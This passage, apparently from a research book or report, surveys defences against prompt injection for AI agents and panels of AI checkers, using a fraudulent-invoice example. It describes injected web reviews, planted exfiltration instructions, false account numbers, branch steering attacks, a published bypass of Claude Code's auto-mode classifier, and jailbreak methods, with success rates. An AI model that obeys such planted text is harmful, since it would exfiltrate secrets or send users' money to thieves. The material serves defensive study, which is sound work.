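Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics that describes how neighbouring particles influence one another. Let *J*ⱼ be 1 if checker *j* approves an item and 0 if it rejects it. Then

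probability of a set of votes ∝ exp(sum of *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + sum of *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ),

where the first sum covers all checkers and the second all pairs. The number *h*ⱼ reflects how readily checker *j* approves, and *W*ⱼₖ how strongly *j* and *k* tend to approve together. The model has one set of values for good items and another for bad ones, and it compares how probable the observed votes are under each.

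If the *W* values are the same for good and bad items, they cancel out in the comparison, leaving a weighted vote whose weights allow for the correlations. If the values differ, agreement between two checkers provides evidence beyond their individual votes.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that checkers B and C each approve half of the good invoices and half of the bad ones, so neither verdict is informative alone. Suppose also that they agree on 90 per cent of bad invoices and only 10 per cent of good ones. Both then approve 45 per cent of bad invoices and 5 per cent of good ones. Approval by both therefore multiplies the odds that an invoice is bad by nine, but under a majority vote of three checkers, those two approvals would be enough to pay it.

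Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the idea with six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The method learned only from the judges' votes, without the right answers. The table shows the percentage of items that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Passages | Comments | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80 | 69 | 60 |
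| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82 | 72 | 61 |
| Same *W* for good and bad items | 88 | 77 | 64 |
| Different *W* for good and bad items | 90 | 79 | 68 |

On the passages, the most flexible version made half as many errors as the majority vote. It needs a lot of data because every pair of judges adds values to estimate, and here it used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. In later results from a larger panel, which Balasubramanian and colleagues presented at ICML, the simpler version did slightly better on summaries.

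Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. These results suggest a less pessimistic view, because the pattern of agreement can contain information that the effective-votes formula leaves out. But the studies used different judges and tasks, so it is unclear how much of Kohli's gap the method would close.

No method that uses only the votes can correct unanimous mistakes. Kohli's nine judges agreed on the right answer for 290 items and on a wrong one for 29. A formula could correct the 29 only by overturning unanimous verdicts, and since ten of those are right for every one that is wrong, it would usually introduce more errors than it fixed.

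## Keeping untrusted text away from some of the checkers

A checker that never receives an invoice's text cannot follow an instruction hidden in it. One way to protect a panel is therefore to give at least one checker only the user's request and the proposed action. Google and Anthropic have both built such checkers into products. A stricter design also keeps the untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

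### The critic in Chrome

Google Chrome includes an agent that can click, type and move between websites for its user. The model that plans the agent's steps has to read web pages, so a page can mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which judges each proposed action before the browser carries it out.

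The critic compares metadata about the action with the user's goal, without receiving unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures. For example, if a user asks the agent to put a T-shirt in a shopping basket, a planted review might lead it to try to open the user's email. The critic hasn't received the review, and it vetoes the action because opening the email doesn't serve the user's goal.

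Related checks limit which websites the agent can use. Before the agent moves to a site outside its current list, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant to the task. An ordinary program also limits the model to writing known public web addresses, since an address can carry private data out of the browser.

Berschadski (2026) gives much the same account eight months later in *Future Mode Part 2*. The critic still analyses only metadata, and Chrome requires a person's approval before a financial transaction. Neither post gives error rates or lists what the metadata include. A page's author chooses the labels on its buttons, so if the metadata include those labels, a little untrusted text still reaches the critic.

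### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves actions such as shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool outputs, which can contain planted instructions, or the agent's own messages, which can contain a persuasive but false justification.

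In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains instructions for the agent to send a project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier never reads the file and doesn't need to, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets anywhere.

The designers also tried adding tool outputs and the agent's messages to the classifier's input, but this made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When they removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, the classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

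The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

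None of these sets tests prompt injection directly. The 17 per cent miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

A separate probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. An attacker's text therefore has to get past the probe and lead the agent to an action that looks harmless to a classifier without access to the text.

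According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a project file of standing instructions, and reviews the final report of each subagent, a helper that carries out part of the task. If a command could destroy unsaved work, the classifier is also told whether any exists. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier still leave out tool outputs, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now reviews the actions instead.

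Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A checker can therefore improve with more context even if it still receives no tool outputs.

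The same post reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models fell for only 0.09 per cent of the attempts without it, or less than one in 720. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable without a checker. Attacks succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time when it had full access and 5.8 per cent when Codex's auto-review, which does read tool outputs, checked its actions. The test can't show which checker is better designed, because the two protected different models.

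Nineteen days after that post, security researcher Rehberger published an attack that got past auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version succeeded in 3 of 5 runs with Claude Opus 5, and two configurations of a second variant succeeded in 3 of 5 and 4 of 5. Each step looked reasonable on its own, so a checker that judges actions one at a time would have trouble spotting such an attack.

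### A planner that never reads the email

Chrome and Claude Code shield only the checker from hostile text, and the planning model still reads it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed shielding the planner too. In his design, a privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two and carries out the actions.

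The controller stores untrusted text under names such as $VAR1, and the privileged model works only with the names. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and pass it to the quarantined model to summarise. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2, without itself having read the email or the summary.

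Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may send the controller a category from a fixed list, because the controller can verify that the category is on the list.

This separation prevents an email or invoice from adding steps to the task, but not from supplying a false value. If the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the pale paragraph can lead the quarantined model to return the thief's account number. The privileged model then orders a payment to $VAR2 without knowing what $VAR2 contains. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw and explains CaMeL, the system they propose as a remedy.

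### An invoice in CaMeL

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before any model reads the untrusted material. Suppose an employee asks the system to pay the latest invoice from Harrow Paper. The invoice gives the supplier's true account, 88206, but the pale paragraph gives the thief's, 30417. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Harrow Paper")
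account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The table follows the invoice through the program.

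| Step | Value | Source on record | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Harrow Paper" | The employee | Yes |
| Line 1 | The invoice text | The supplier's file | No |
| Line 2 | 30417 | The invoice, through the quarantined model | No |
| Line 3 | £4,200 | The invoice, through the quarantined model | No |
| Line 4 | Payment of £4,200 to 30417 | Lines 2 and 3 | No, so the policy denies it |

The paragraph misled the quarantined model, but the account number it returned still counts as untrusted. So does any value made from a mixture of trusted and untrusted material, which means that copying or rewriting a value cannot make it trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that would stop this payment:

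if the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source.

The rule would also stop an honest payment, because the true account number and amount would come from the same file. The company could have the program take the account number from the supplier register and relax the rule for amounts. The thief could then change the amount Harrow Paper receives but couldn't redirect the payment to another account. Alternatively, an employee could approve each payment the rule stops.

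That second option depends on people reading what they approve. Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment described in its August post, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

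### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks with comparable task performance.

Later runs were less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the researchers' own, less restrictive defence. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97. On the banking tasks, the closest to paying invoices, it completed 6 of 16.

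Security rules caused only part of this shortfall. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed both with CaMeL and with an extended version because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss from this type of defence at up to 30 per cent of task completion. They also object that researchers usually count a task as a failure if the defended agent needs a person's approval, while the undefended agent is allowed to act as though someone had approved everything.

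Prudentia is designed to reduce the number of approvals the user has to give. It builds on FIDES, an earlier defence in which the planner chooses one step at a time and may read untrusted text if it has to, after which its important actions need the user's approval. Prudentia tells the planner about these rules and lets it ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

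Endorsement could be risky for the invoice company. Once an employee endorses an invoice, the planner treats all of it as trusted, including a pale paragraph the employee may have overlooked.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of Python make such analysis difficult. CaMeLoT translates the program into a simplified model with a finite number of states, then checks that model against rules about the order of events. For example, a company could require a manager's approval before any large payment. If the program breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and can try again.

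This method covered 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

### Plans that depend on what is on the screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen can't follow one fixed sequence of steps, because it doesn't know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it could anticipate. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and reports which situation applies.

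These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The system, CaMeL-NOVA, kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models and used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

A misleading web page can't add a new branch to the program, but it can cause the program to take the wrong one. Foerster and colleagues had an independent model check the quarantined model's report against the same screenshot, but an attack still got past both models because the attacker's image reached the second one too.

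In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that 65 of 74 branch steering attacks succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. None succeeded against their own system, COBRA, which fixes in advance the sites that each branch may contact and the values it may send. An ordinary program then compares every outgoing request with those limits.

COBRA's limits depend on how accurately the planner interprets the request. In a check of 30 cases, the planner set the limits correctly in 28, too strictly in one and too loosely in one. If a request lacks a critical value, such as a delivery address, COBRA is meant to ask the user for it. In a follow-up test with no attack, it completed 10 of 11 tasks when a simulated user supplied the value, but none when the user told it to use the record on file.

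COBRA also completes fewer tasks because its planner cannot see the screen. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 39 per cent of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51 per cent for an ordinary agent using the same model.

### Numbers and fixed choices instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the separation between the two models. The quarantined model may pass information to the privileged one, but only as a whole number, a decimal number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence of instructions. The design also limits how many values the model can pass at once, since a long series of numbers could encode text.

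One test case is a shopping agent that must consider product reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. No injection attack succeeded in this case or in two others.

Jacob and colleagues do not address attacks that supply false information without changing the agent's task. For example, a fake review can still earn a high score. The table shows what the same approach would achieve for an invoice.

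| Value from the invoice | Form | Room for an instruction? | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Number | No | The total |
| Due date | Three whole numbers | No | The date, which could cause an early payment |
| Supplier | Choice from the register | No | Which supplier sent the invoice |
| Account number | Fixed number of digits | No | Whose account it is |
| Payment reference | Free text | Yes | Anything |

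Some countries' account numbers contain letters as well as digits. These are short pieces of text, so the company would need a program that accepts only the exact format. The software could generate a number for the payment reference instead of copying the supplier's words.

The thief's account number, 30417, is in a valid format, so it passes this filter unchanged. A checker that receives it is safe from the pale paragraph's instructions but still needs the supplier register to discover that the number is wrong. If one quarantined model extracts the values for all three checkers, its mistakes reach all three, just as a weak model's summary misled several strong models in Wang and Mannby's simulation.

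### What a checker cannot judge without the document

Withholding text from a checker does little harm when an action looks wrong in itself. Sending secret settings to an unknown address is suspicious whatever prompted it. But a payment of £4,200 to account 30417 looks like any other, and a checker that knows only that the employee wants to pay Harrow Paper has no reason to reject it. Such a checker also can't detect an honest mistake. If the agent misreads £4,200 as £42,000, only a checker with the invoice, or another record of the order, can notice the mismatch.

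Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in Claude Code. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a tool's output or made it up. COBRA has a similar gap on shopping sites. Some checkout requests contain only item codes, so the program that inspects them can't enforce a limit on the total price.

Untrusted text can also reach a checker inside the action it is checking. Fixed fields prevent this for payments, but an agent that writes emails or scripts may copy a hostile sentence into them. Claude Code's classifier has to read such a script because it judges what the script would do. Zingrillo and colleagues ran one set of 21 attacks against COBRA, and its rules could not cover two of them, which depended on the meaning of text in a comment that the agent was allowed to post.

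Untrusted text can also reach a checker through a summary. A subagent may read a hostile page and repeat part of it in its final report, which Claude Code's classifier then reviews. Willison warned in 2023 that anything a quarantined model writes is as untrustworthy as what it has read. If a company replaces an invoice with a model's summary, the supplier's text may therefore still reach the checker.

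For the invoice company, a checker with a restricted view is most useful when paired with one that reads the invoice, with both required to approve. The restricted checker compares the account number with the supplier register. It never receives the supplier's text, so an injected paragraph doesn't reach it, even if that paragraph fools the other checker. The other checker compares the amount with the invoice, so it catches a misread total that the restricted checker may miss.

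Even when both must approve, only the restricted checker protects against a paragraph that fools every checker that reads it. If that checker misses 5 per cent of payments to a changed account, that 5 per cent will go through, however many other checkers read the invoice.

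## Giving each checker an altered input or separate evidence

At least one checker has to read the invoice, because only the invoice shows what the supplier is asking for. A company can still reduce the chance that all its checkers fail on the same text by giving each one a differently worded copy, building them so that text which hijacks one makes another fail visibly, or having each consult a different record. Engineers used versions of all these ideas before language models existed.

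### Running one program on altered data

Many software faults cause failures only for particular combinations of values, so a program can fail on one input and correctly handle another that is almost identical. *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) therefore proposed running one program on several versions of the same input, produced by a process called re-expression. For example, radar readings are never exact, so a reading shifted slightly within the margin of error is just as valid as the original.

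One design runs a separate test on the program's output and, if the output fails, re-expresses the input and tries again. Another runs several copies of the program on different versions of the input and has them vote. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, instead treat an unexpected difference between the outputs as a sign of an error.

Ammann and Knight tried the retry design on seven faults from the missile-interceptor programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They moved each radar point a short distance in a random direction, on a map with coordinates from −40 to 40. The table shows the share of failures that remained, assuming a perfect test of the output. The results are from an early version of their paper, printed in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987).

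| Fault | One retry, points moved by 0.001 | Three retries, points moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 7.1 | 92% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 99% | 7% |
| 6.2 | 100% | 75% |

The results differ because each fault affects a different range of inputs, which Ammann and Knight call its failure region. A small shift moves an input out of a tiny region but not a large one. The slices they plotted through the regions for faults 6.2 and 6.3 differed in area by a factor of billions.

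Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, and *q* is the chance that a re-expressed version of a failing input fails too. With *n* retries,

failure rate = *p* × average of *q*ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.5 for every failing input, three retries remove seven-eighths of the failures. But if *q* is 0 for half of these inputs and 1 for the other half, the first retry removes half the failures and later ones remove none.

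### Rewording the document

The equivalent for invoices is to reword the document separately for each checker. Here *q* is the chance that an injected paragraph still fools a checker after rewording. An attack that depends on an exact phrase or a strange string of characters has a low *q*. With three checkers, the paragraph fools all of them 0.8 per cent of the time if *q* is 0.2, and 86 per cent of the time if *q* is 0.95. A thief who expects rewording can test different paragraphs in advance and keep those with a high *q*.

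*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested rewording as a defense against injections that imitate the style of the surrounding document. In one case, a passage written like an analyst's comment argued that a fund with medium-high risk was low-risk. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted this, but gave the right rating after Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the document in neutral language. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

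| Model | All documents, original | All documents, reworded | Financial documents, original | Financial documents, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 3.3 |

Rewording a document cost at most 0.3 cents and took about two seconds, and the models completed slightly more of their legitimate tasks when it was used. Pai suggests that some attacks on financial documents survived because genuine financial writing is full of authoritative recommendations, which a neutral rewrite keeps. The financial figures come from only 30 trials each, the models are small or old, and the attacker did not try to defeat the rewording.

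The rewriting model in these tests used neutral language, which removed the tone of command as well as changing the words. Paraphrasing that keeps the command may have no effect. *GitInject* (2026) describes two attacks on an AI coding agent, one of which aimed to manipulate its approval of a software change. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each attack. All 20 succeeded in the project's file of standing instructions and failed in the description of the change. The original wording had given the same results, so only the location made a difference. The test covered one model and ran each paraphrase once in each place.

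False claims can still succeed after translation. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI payment agents, found that planted claims succeeded in 81.1 per cent of trials across ten languages, ranging from 44.4 per cent in Russian to 100 per cent in German, Spanish and Japanese. Paraphrased claims also worked, though not on every model. The researchers attribute the difference to how developers had trained the models to treat such claims.

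For checkers that run their own searches, rewording the query helps even less than rewording a document. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested five paraphrases of each query on 11 document collections. Paraphrasing typically reduced how often the planted document appeared in the top five results by less than 10 per cent, and attackers who prepared for paraphrasing recovered the loss.

More drastic changes to the text can stop more attacks, but they also make honest documents harder to judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a method that splits words into unusual pieces before an AI judge reads them. On translation tasks, it cut the success rate of attackers who did not know about the defence from about 60 to 17 per cent, but it scored only 30 per cent on a measure of how well the judges kept their normal scoring of honest text. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that altering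 the input reduced attacks on one model but not on another.

A panel should not rely on one rewritten copy, any more than on one summary, because injected text might cause the rewriting model to keep a sentence unchanged. Separate rewrites reduce this risk, but they cannot correct the false account number on the thief's invoice, because re-expression has to preserve the information in the document.

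### Hiding the user's request

*MELON* (2025) describes a defence that changes the agent's task instead of the document. The system runs the agent twice on the same tool outputs, once with the user's request and once with that request masked (replaced by a neutral task). It reports an attack if an action in the normal run closely matches one in the masked run, because the user's request can't have caused the action in the masked run.

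Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay account 30417. If the agent tries to make that payment in both runs, the agreement is a warning sign, because the instruction probably came from the invoice. But suppose the employee asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the pale paragraph only states that the account number has changed. The masked agent has no reason to pay anyone, so there may be no matching payment to raise an alarm.

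*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence and several others, including CaMeL, against attacks that adapt to the target. None of the defences combined strong security with strong performance on ordinary tasks.

### Copies that cannot all accept the same attack

Altering an input at random gives a program only a chance of avoiding a failure. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) wanted a guarantee against particular classes of attack. They ran several variants of a program on the same input, and designed the variants so that an attack on one would make another fail visibly.

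Some attacks work by making a program use a specific memory address. In one of the designs, one variant of the program uses only addresses that begin with 0 and the other uses only addresses that begin with 1. Both receive the attacker's input, and whichever address the attacker chooses is invalid in one of them, so that variant crashes. A monitoring program then stops the other variant before it can send anything out. This works against these attacks even if the attacker knows exactly how both variants work, because no address can begin with both 0 and 1.

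Cox and colleagues base the guarantee on two conditions:

- **Normal equivalence:** on every ordinary input, the variants stay in equivalent states.
- **Detection:** any input in the chosen class of attacks that hijacks one variant must put another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm.

Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, later combined this approach with re-expression. On Unix systems, user number 0 is the administrator. In their design, one variant stores user numbers normally, and the other stores them with nearly all their binary digits flipped. The program's own user numbers go through the correct conversion for each variant, but an attacker's number does not. If an attack overwrites the stored number with 0, one variant interprets it as the administrator and the other as a different user. Detection requires that, for every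 stored value *x*,

meaning of *x* in variant 1 ≠ meaning of *x* in variant 2.

Any disagreement triggers an alarm instead of a vote. The guarantee covers only attacks that replace the whole value, because changing a bit could go unnoticed if both variants store that bit the same way.

Variants do not provide this guarantee just by being different. Cox and colleagues considered running the variants on two types of processor, but concluded that it would be very hard to prove that no attack could work on both. In 1984, Sjoerd Mullender and Robbert van Renesse won a programming contest with a sequence of bytes that was a valid program on two types of computer and did something different on each. Using AI checkers from different companies has the same limitation, because one injection can work on several models.

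### Why plain language makes the conditions hard to meet

Normal equivalence is hard to achieve because language models can give different verdicts on the same honest invoice. Cox and colleagues had this problem even with ordinary software. Their first prototype ran the variants on separate machines, so a web page that showed the time could differ between them and cause a false alarm.

*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) illustrates how a model's answers to different versions of a text can disagree even without an attack. The system gives a model the same text in plain form, in an encoding called Base64, and in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the model then combines its three answers. In one example, it answers a mathematics question incorrectly in Base64 but correctly in the other two versions. Combining the answers corrects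 the error, but a system that treated every disagreement as an attack would have raised a false alarm.

Another design by Cox and colleagues puts a tag before every program instruction, with a different tag for each variant. Each variant checks for its own tag before running an instruction. An attacker who inserts the same instructions into both variants can match only one of the tags, so the other variant raises an alarm.

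An AI panel could imitate this by giving each checker its own instruction format and telling it to reject any document that contains instructions in another format. A program could verify the tags on the company's instructions, but the checker is still a language model and may obey an ordinary, untagged sentence in the invoice. A false account number could also mislead the checkers without looking like an instruction in any format.

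*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence similar to a secret instruction format. The defence randomly varies the layout of the prompt and the markers that separate the developer's instructions from outside text, and adds only 0.06 milliseconds per request. This makes it harder for an attacker to imitate the format of a conversation, which is how most of the successful attacks in *CounterSteer* worked. But it depends on the attacker not being able to predict the format, and it doesn't ensure that text that hijacks one checker will break another. No published panel of language models appears to meet both of Cox and colleagues' conditions.

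### Checking different records

Giving checkers separate evidence can expose a false account number that would survive rewording the document. For example, one checker could compare the payment with the invoice, another with the purchase order and a third with the supplier register. Nuclear plants use the same principle, called signal diversity. The table shows which record can confirm each fact.

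| Fact | Invoice | Purchase order | Supplier register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Supplier's claim | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | Supplier's claim | Yes, if the order states a price | No |
| Account number | Supplier's claim | Usually not | Yes |

These checkers answer different questions, so all three need to approve. Otherwise the other two could outvote the register checker about the account.

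The table also shows that the account number has only one independent source, so if the register checker makes a mistake, the other two probably won't catch it. A second source, such as the account used for previous payments, would provide redundancy. The benchmark by He and Yu has this kind of redundancy. Its three packages of evidence on a request for emergency access to a computer system come from the access request, the incident record and the directory of permissions.

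Sources are separate only if no single person or mistake can make them all wrong. If staff copy account numbers from invoices into the register, the thief's number will soon appear in both. If the account numbers in the list of previous payments come from the register, the list adds no protection against a false entry there.

Different views of one document are not separate sources either. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes an AI agent that compares a web page's code, the description that screen readers use, and the text visible in a screenshot. The researchers attacked these channels in pairs. All 300 attacks on channels with added protection against forgery failed, but all 100 on a pair without it succeeded. Requiring the channels to agree did not help when the attacker could forge both.

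A company also has to decide which source to trust for each fact. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a document's owner has the authority to decide from what the owner does not. For example, a supplier may set the amount on its own bill, but a job applicant may not declare that the personnel department has approved the application. Similarly, a supplier's invoice cannot establish that the finance department has confirmed a new account, so a checker should look for that confirmation in the finance department's own records. The supplier is entitled to state the amount, however, so the company would need the purchase order to discover that the amount is inflated.

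Giving checkers separate evidence usually takes more work than rewording the input, because the company has to connect each checker to another system, control who can see the records and keep them accurate. The benefit is also uncertain, since Zheng and colleagues found none in their test on financial documents.

### Disagreement as an alarm

If two checkers read the same poisoned invoice and both accept it, their agreement hides the fraud. Giving them separate evidence makes them more likely to disagree, as it did in He and Yu's simulation. Suppose an injected paragraph makes the checker that reads the invoice approve 90 per cent of payments to a thief's account, while a checker that reads only the register wrongly approves 5 per cent. The paragraph never reaches the register checker, so assume that the two checkers' errors are independent. Of 100 such payments, the checkers disagree about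 86, both reject nine or ten, and both approve four or five. If both had read the invoice and accepted it in the same 90 cases, they would never have disagreed, and 90 payments would have gone through.

Honest payments can cause disagreement too, for example when a supplier has changed banks and the register is out of date. If this affects 0.5 per cent of honest payments, and 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, the company gets about 500 false alarms alongside the 86 correct ones, so roughly one disagreement in seven indicates fraud. Staff can investigate each one efficiently because they know that the account numbers on the invoice and in the register differ.

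### Removing reach or removing weakness

One input defeats a whole panel only if it reaches every checker and every checker is vulnerable to it. The table compares how the three methods affect these conditions.

| Method | Does it stop the input reaching every checker? | Does it remove the shared weakness? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | No | Partly, for attacks that depend on wording | False facts and commands that survive rewording |
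| Built-in differences | No | Yes, for a defined class of attack, if both conditions hold | Attacks outside that class |
| Separate evidence | Yes, if the sources are truly separate | No | False entries in the other records, and facts that only one record covers |

Using a different model for each checker addresses only part of the shared weakness because, as Ghanem points out, checkers can also share the sources they search and the standard they check against. Giving each checker separate evidence can change both, even if every checker runs on the same model.

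The company can combine the methods by having one checker read a reworded invoice and another compare the account number with the register, and requiring both to approve the payment. A thief who gets a false account number into the register would no longer need an injection, because the invoice and the register would match. The company should therefore call the supplier, on a phone number already on file, before anyone changes an account number in the register.

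## Testing a panel of checkers as a whole

Testing each invoice checker alone gives the company three miss rates, but multiplying those rates doesn't give the rate at which bad payments get past all three checkers. The company has to test the checkers together, and it needs to know what each kind of test measures.

### Three questions about one panel

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse. For a fraudulent invoice, they are:

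- Can a thief fool each checker, using a different text for each?
- Does one text fool all the checkers when each reads it separately?
- How often does a thief get past the panel as it actually runs?

The table shows four possible situations for a single fraudulent payment that two checkers, A and B, must both approve.

| Situation | Can some text fool each checker? | Does a tested text fool both? | Can the thief get past the panel? |
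|---|---|---|---|
| Some texts fool A and others fool B, but none fools both | Yes | No | No |
| The same, except that a text nobody tested fools both | Yes | No | Yes |
| The only text that fools both stops working when the live system rewords the invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| No text fools B alone, but B gives in when it sees A's approval | No | No | Yes |

The only safe inference from one column to another is that if a text fools both checkers, each can be fooled. A company that tests its checkers separately would get the same results in the top two situations, although the thief succeeds in only one of them. In the bottom situation, the panel has a weakness that neither checker has alone, because the transcript carries A's verdict to B.

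### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied all three questions for safeguards against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model produce harmful material it should refuse. They used 100 harmful requests and two small open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2.

The seven safeguards were a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two filters that look for unusual text, two probes that read the target model's internal activity, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a wrapper that runs several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority. One automated attack put stock sentences in front of each request, and another had a language model rewrite the request. Both attacks adapted to the safeguard being tested. The table shows the percentage of attempts that got a harmful answer from Vicuna.

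| Safeguard | Stock-sentence attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 |
| Altered copies | 65 | 19 |
| Instruction to refuse | 75 | 7 |

The guard model stopped nearly all the stock-sentence attacks, but 19 per cent of rewriting attacks succeeded against it. Since only 22 per cent succeeded with no safeguard, the guard may have added almost no protection against rewriting. The rewriting attack tried far fewer texts, about 24 per request compared with 720 for the stock-sentence attack. The instruction to refuse was useless against stock sentences but was the best defence against rewriting. The filters and probes made little difference to either attack. A company that tested with only one of these attacks would have chosen a safeguard that did badly against the other.

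### Correlation needs a baseline

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the safeguards were vulnerable on the same requests by attacking each one separately with stock sentences and calculating phi for every pair. Among pairs without the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

They then ran the same attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguard. The average phi between two of these runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline by more than 0.03, and the baseline varied from 0.56 to 0.66. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the study could not show that any pair's failures were more correlated than those of two runs of one attack. The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion, with a lower baseline. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt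 and Lee's model.

The baseline needs several runs. On Llama 2, two runs gave a phi of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. After a third run, the average fell to 0.30 and eight pairs exceeded it, but the estimates were too scattered to establish whether any pair was really above the baseline.

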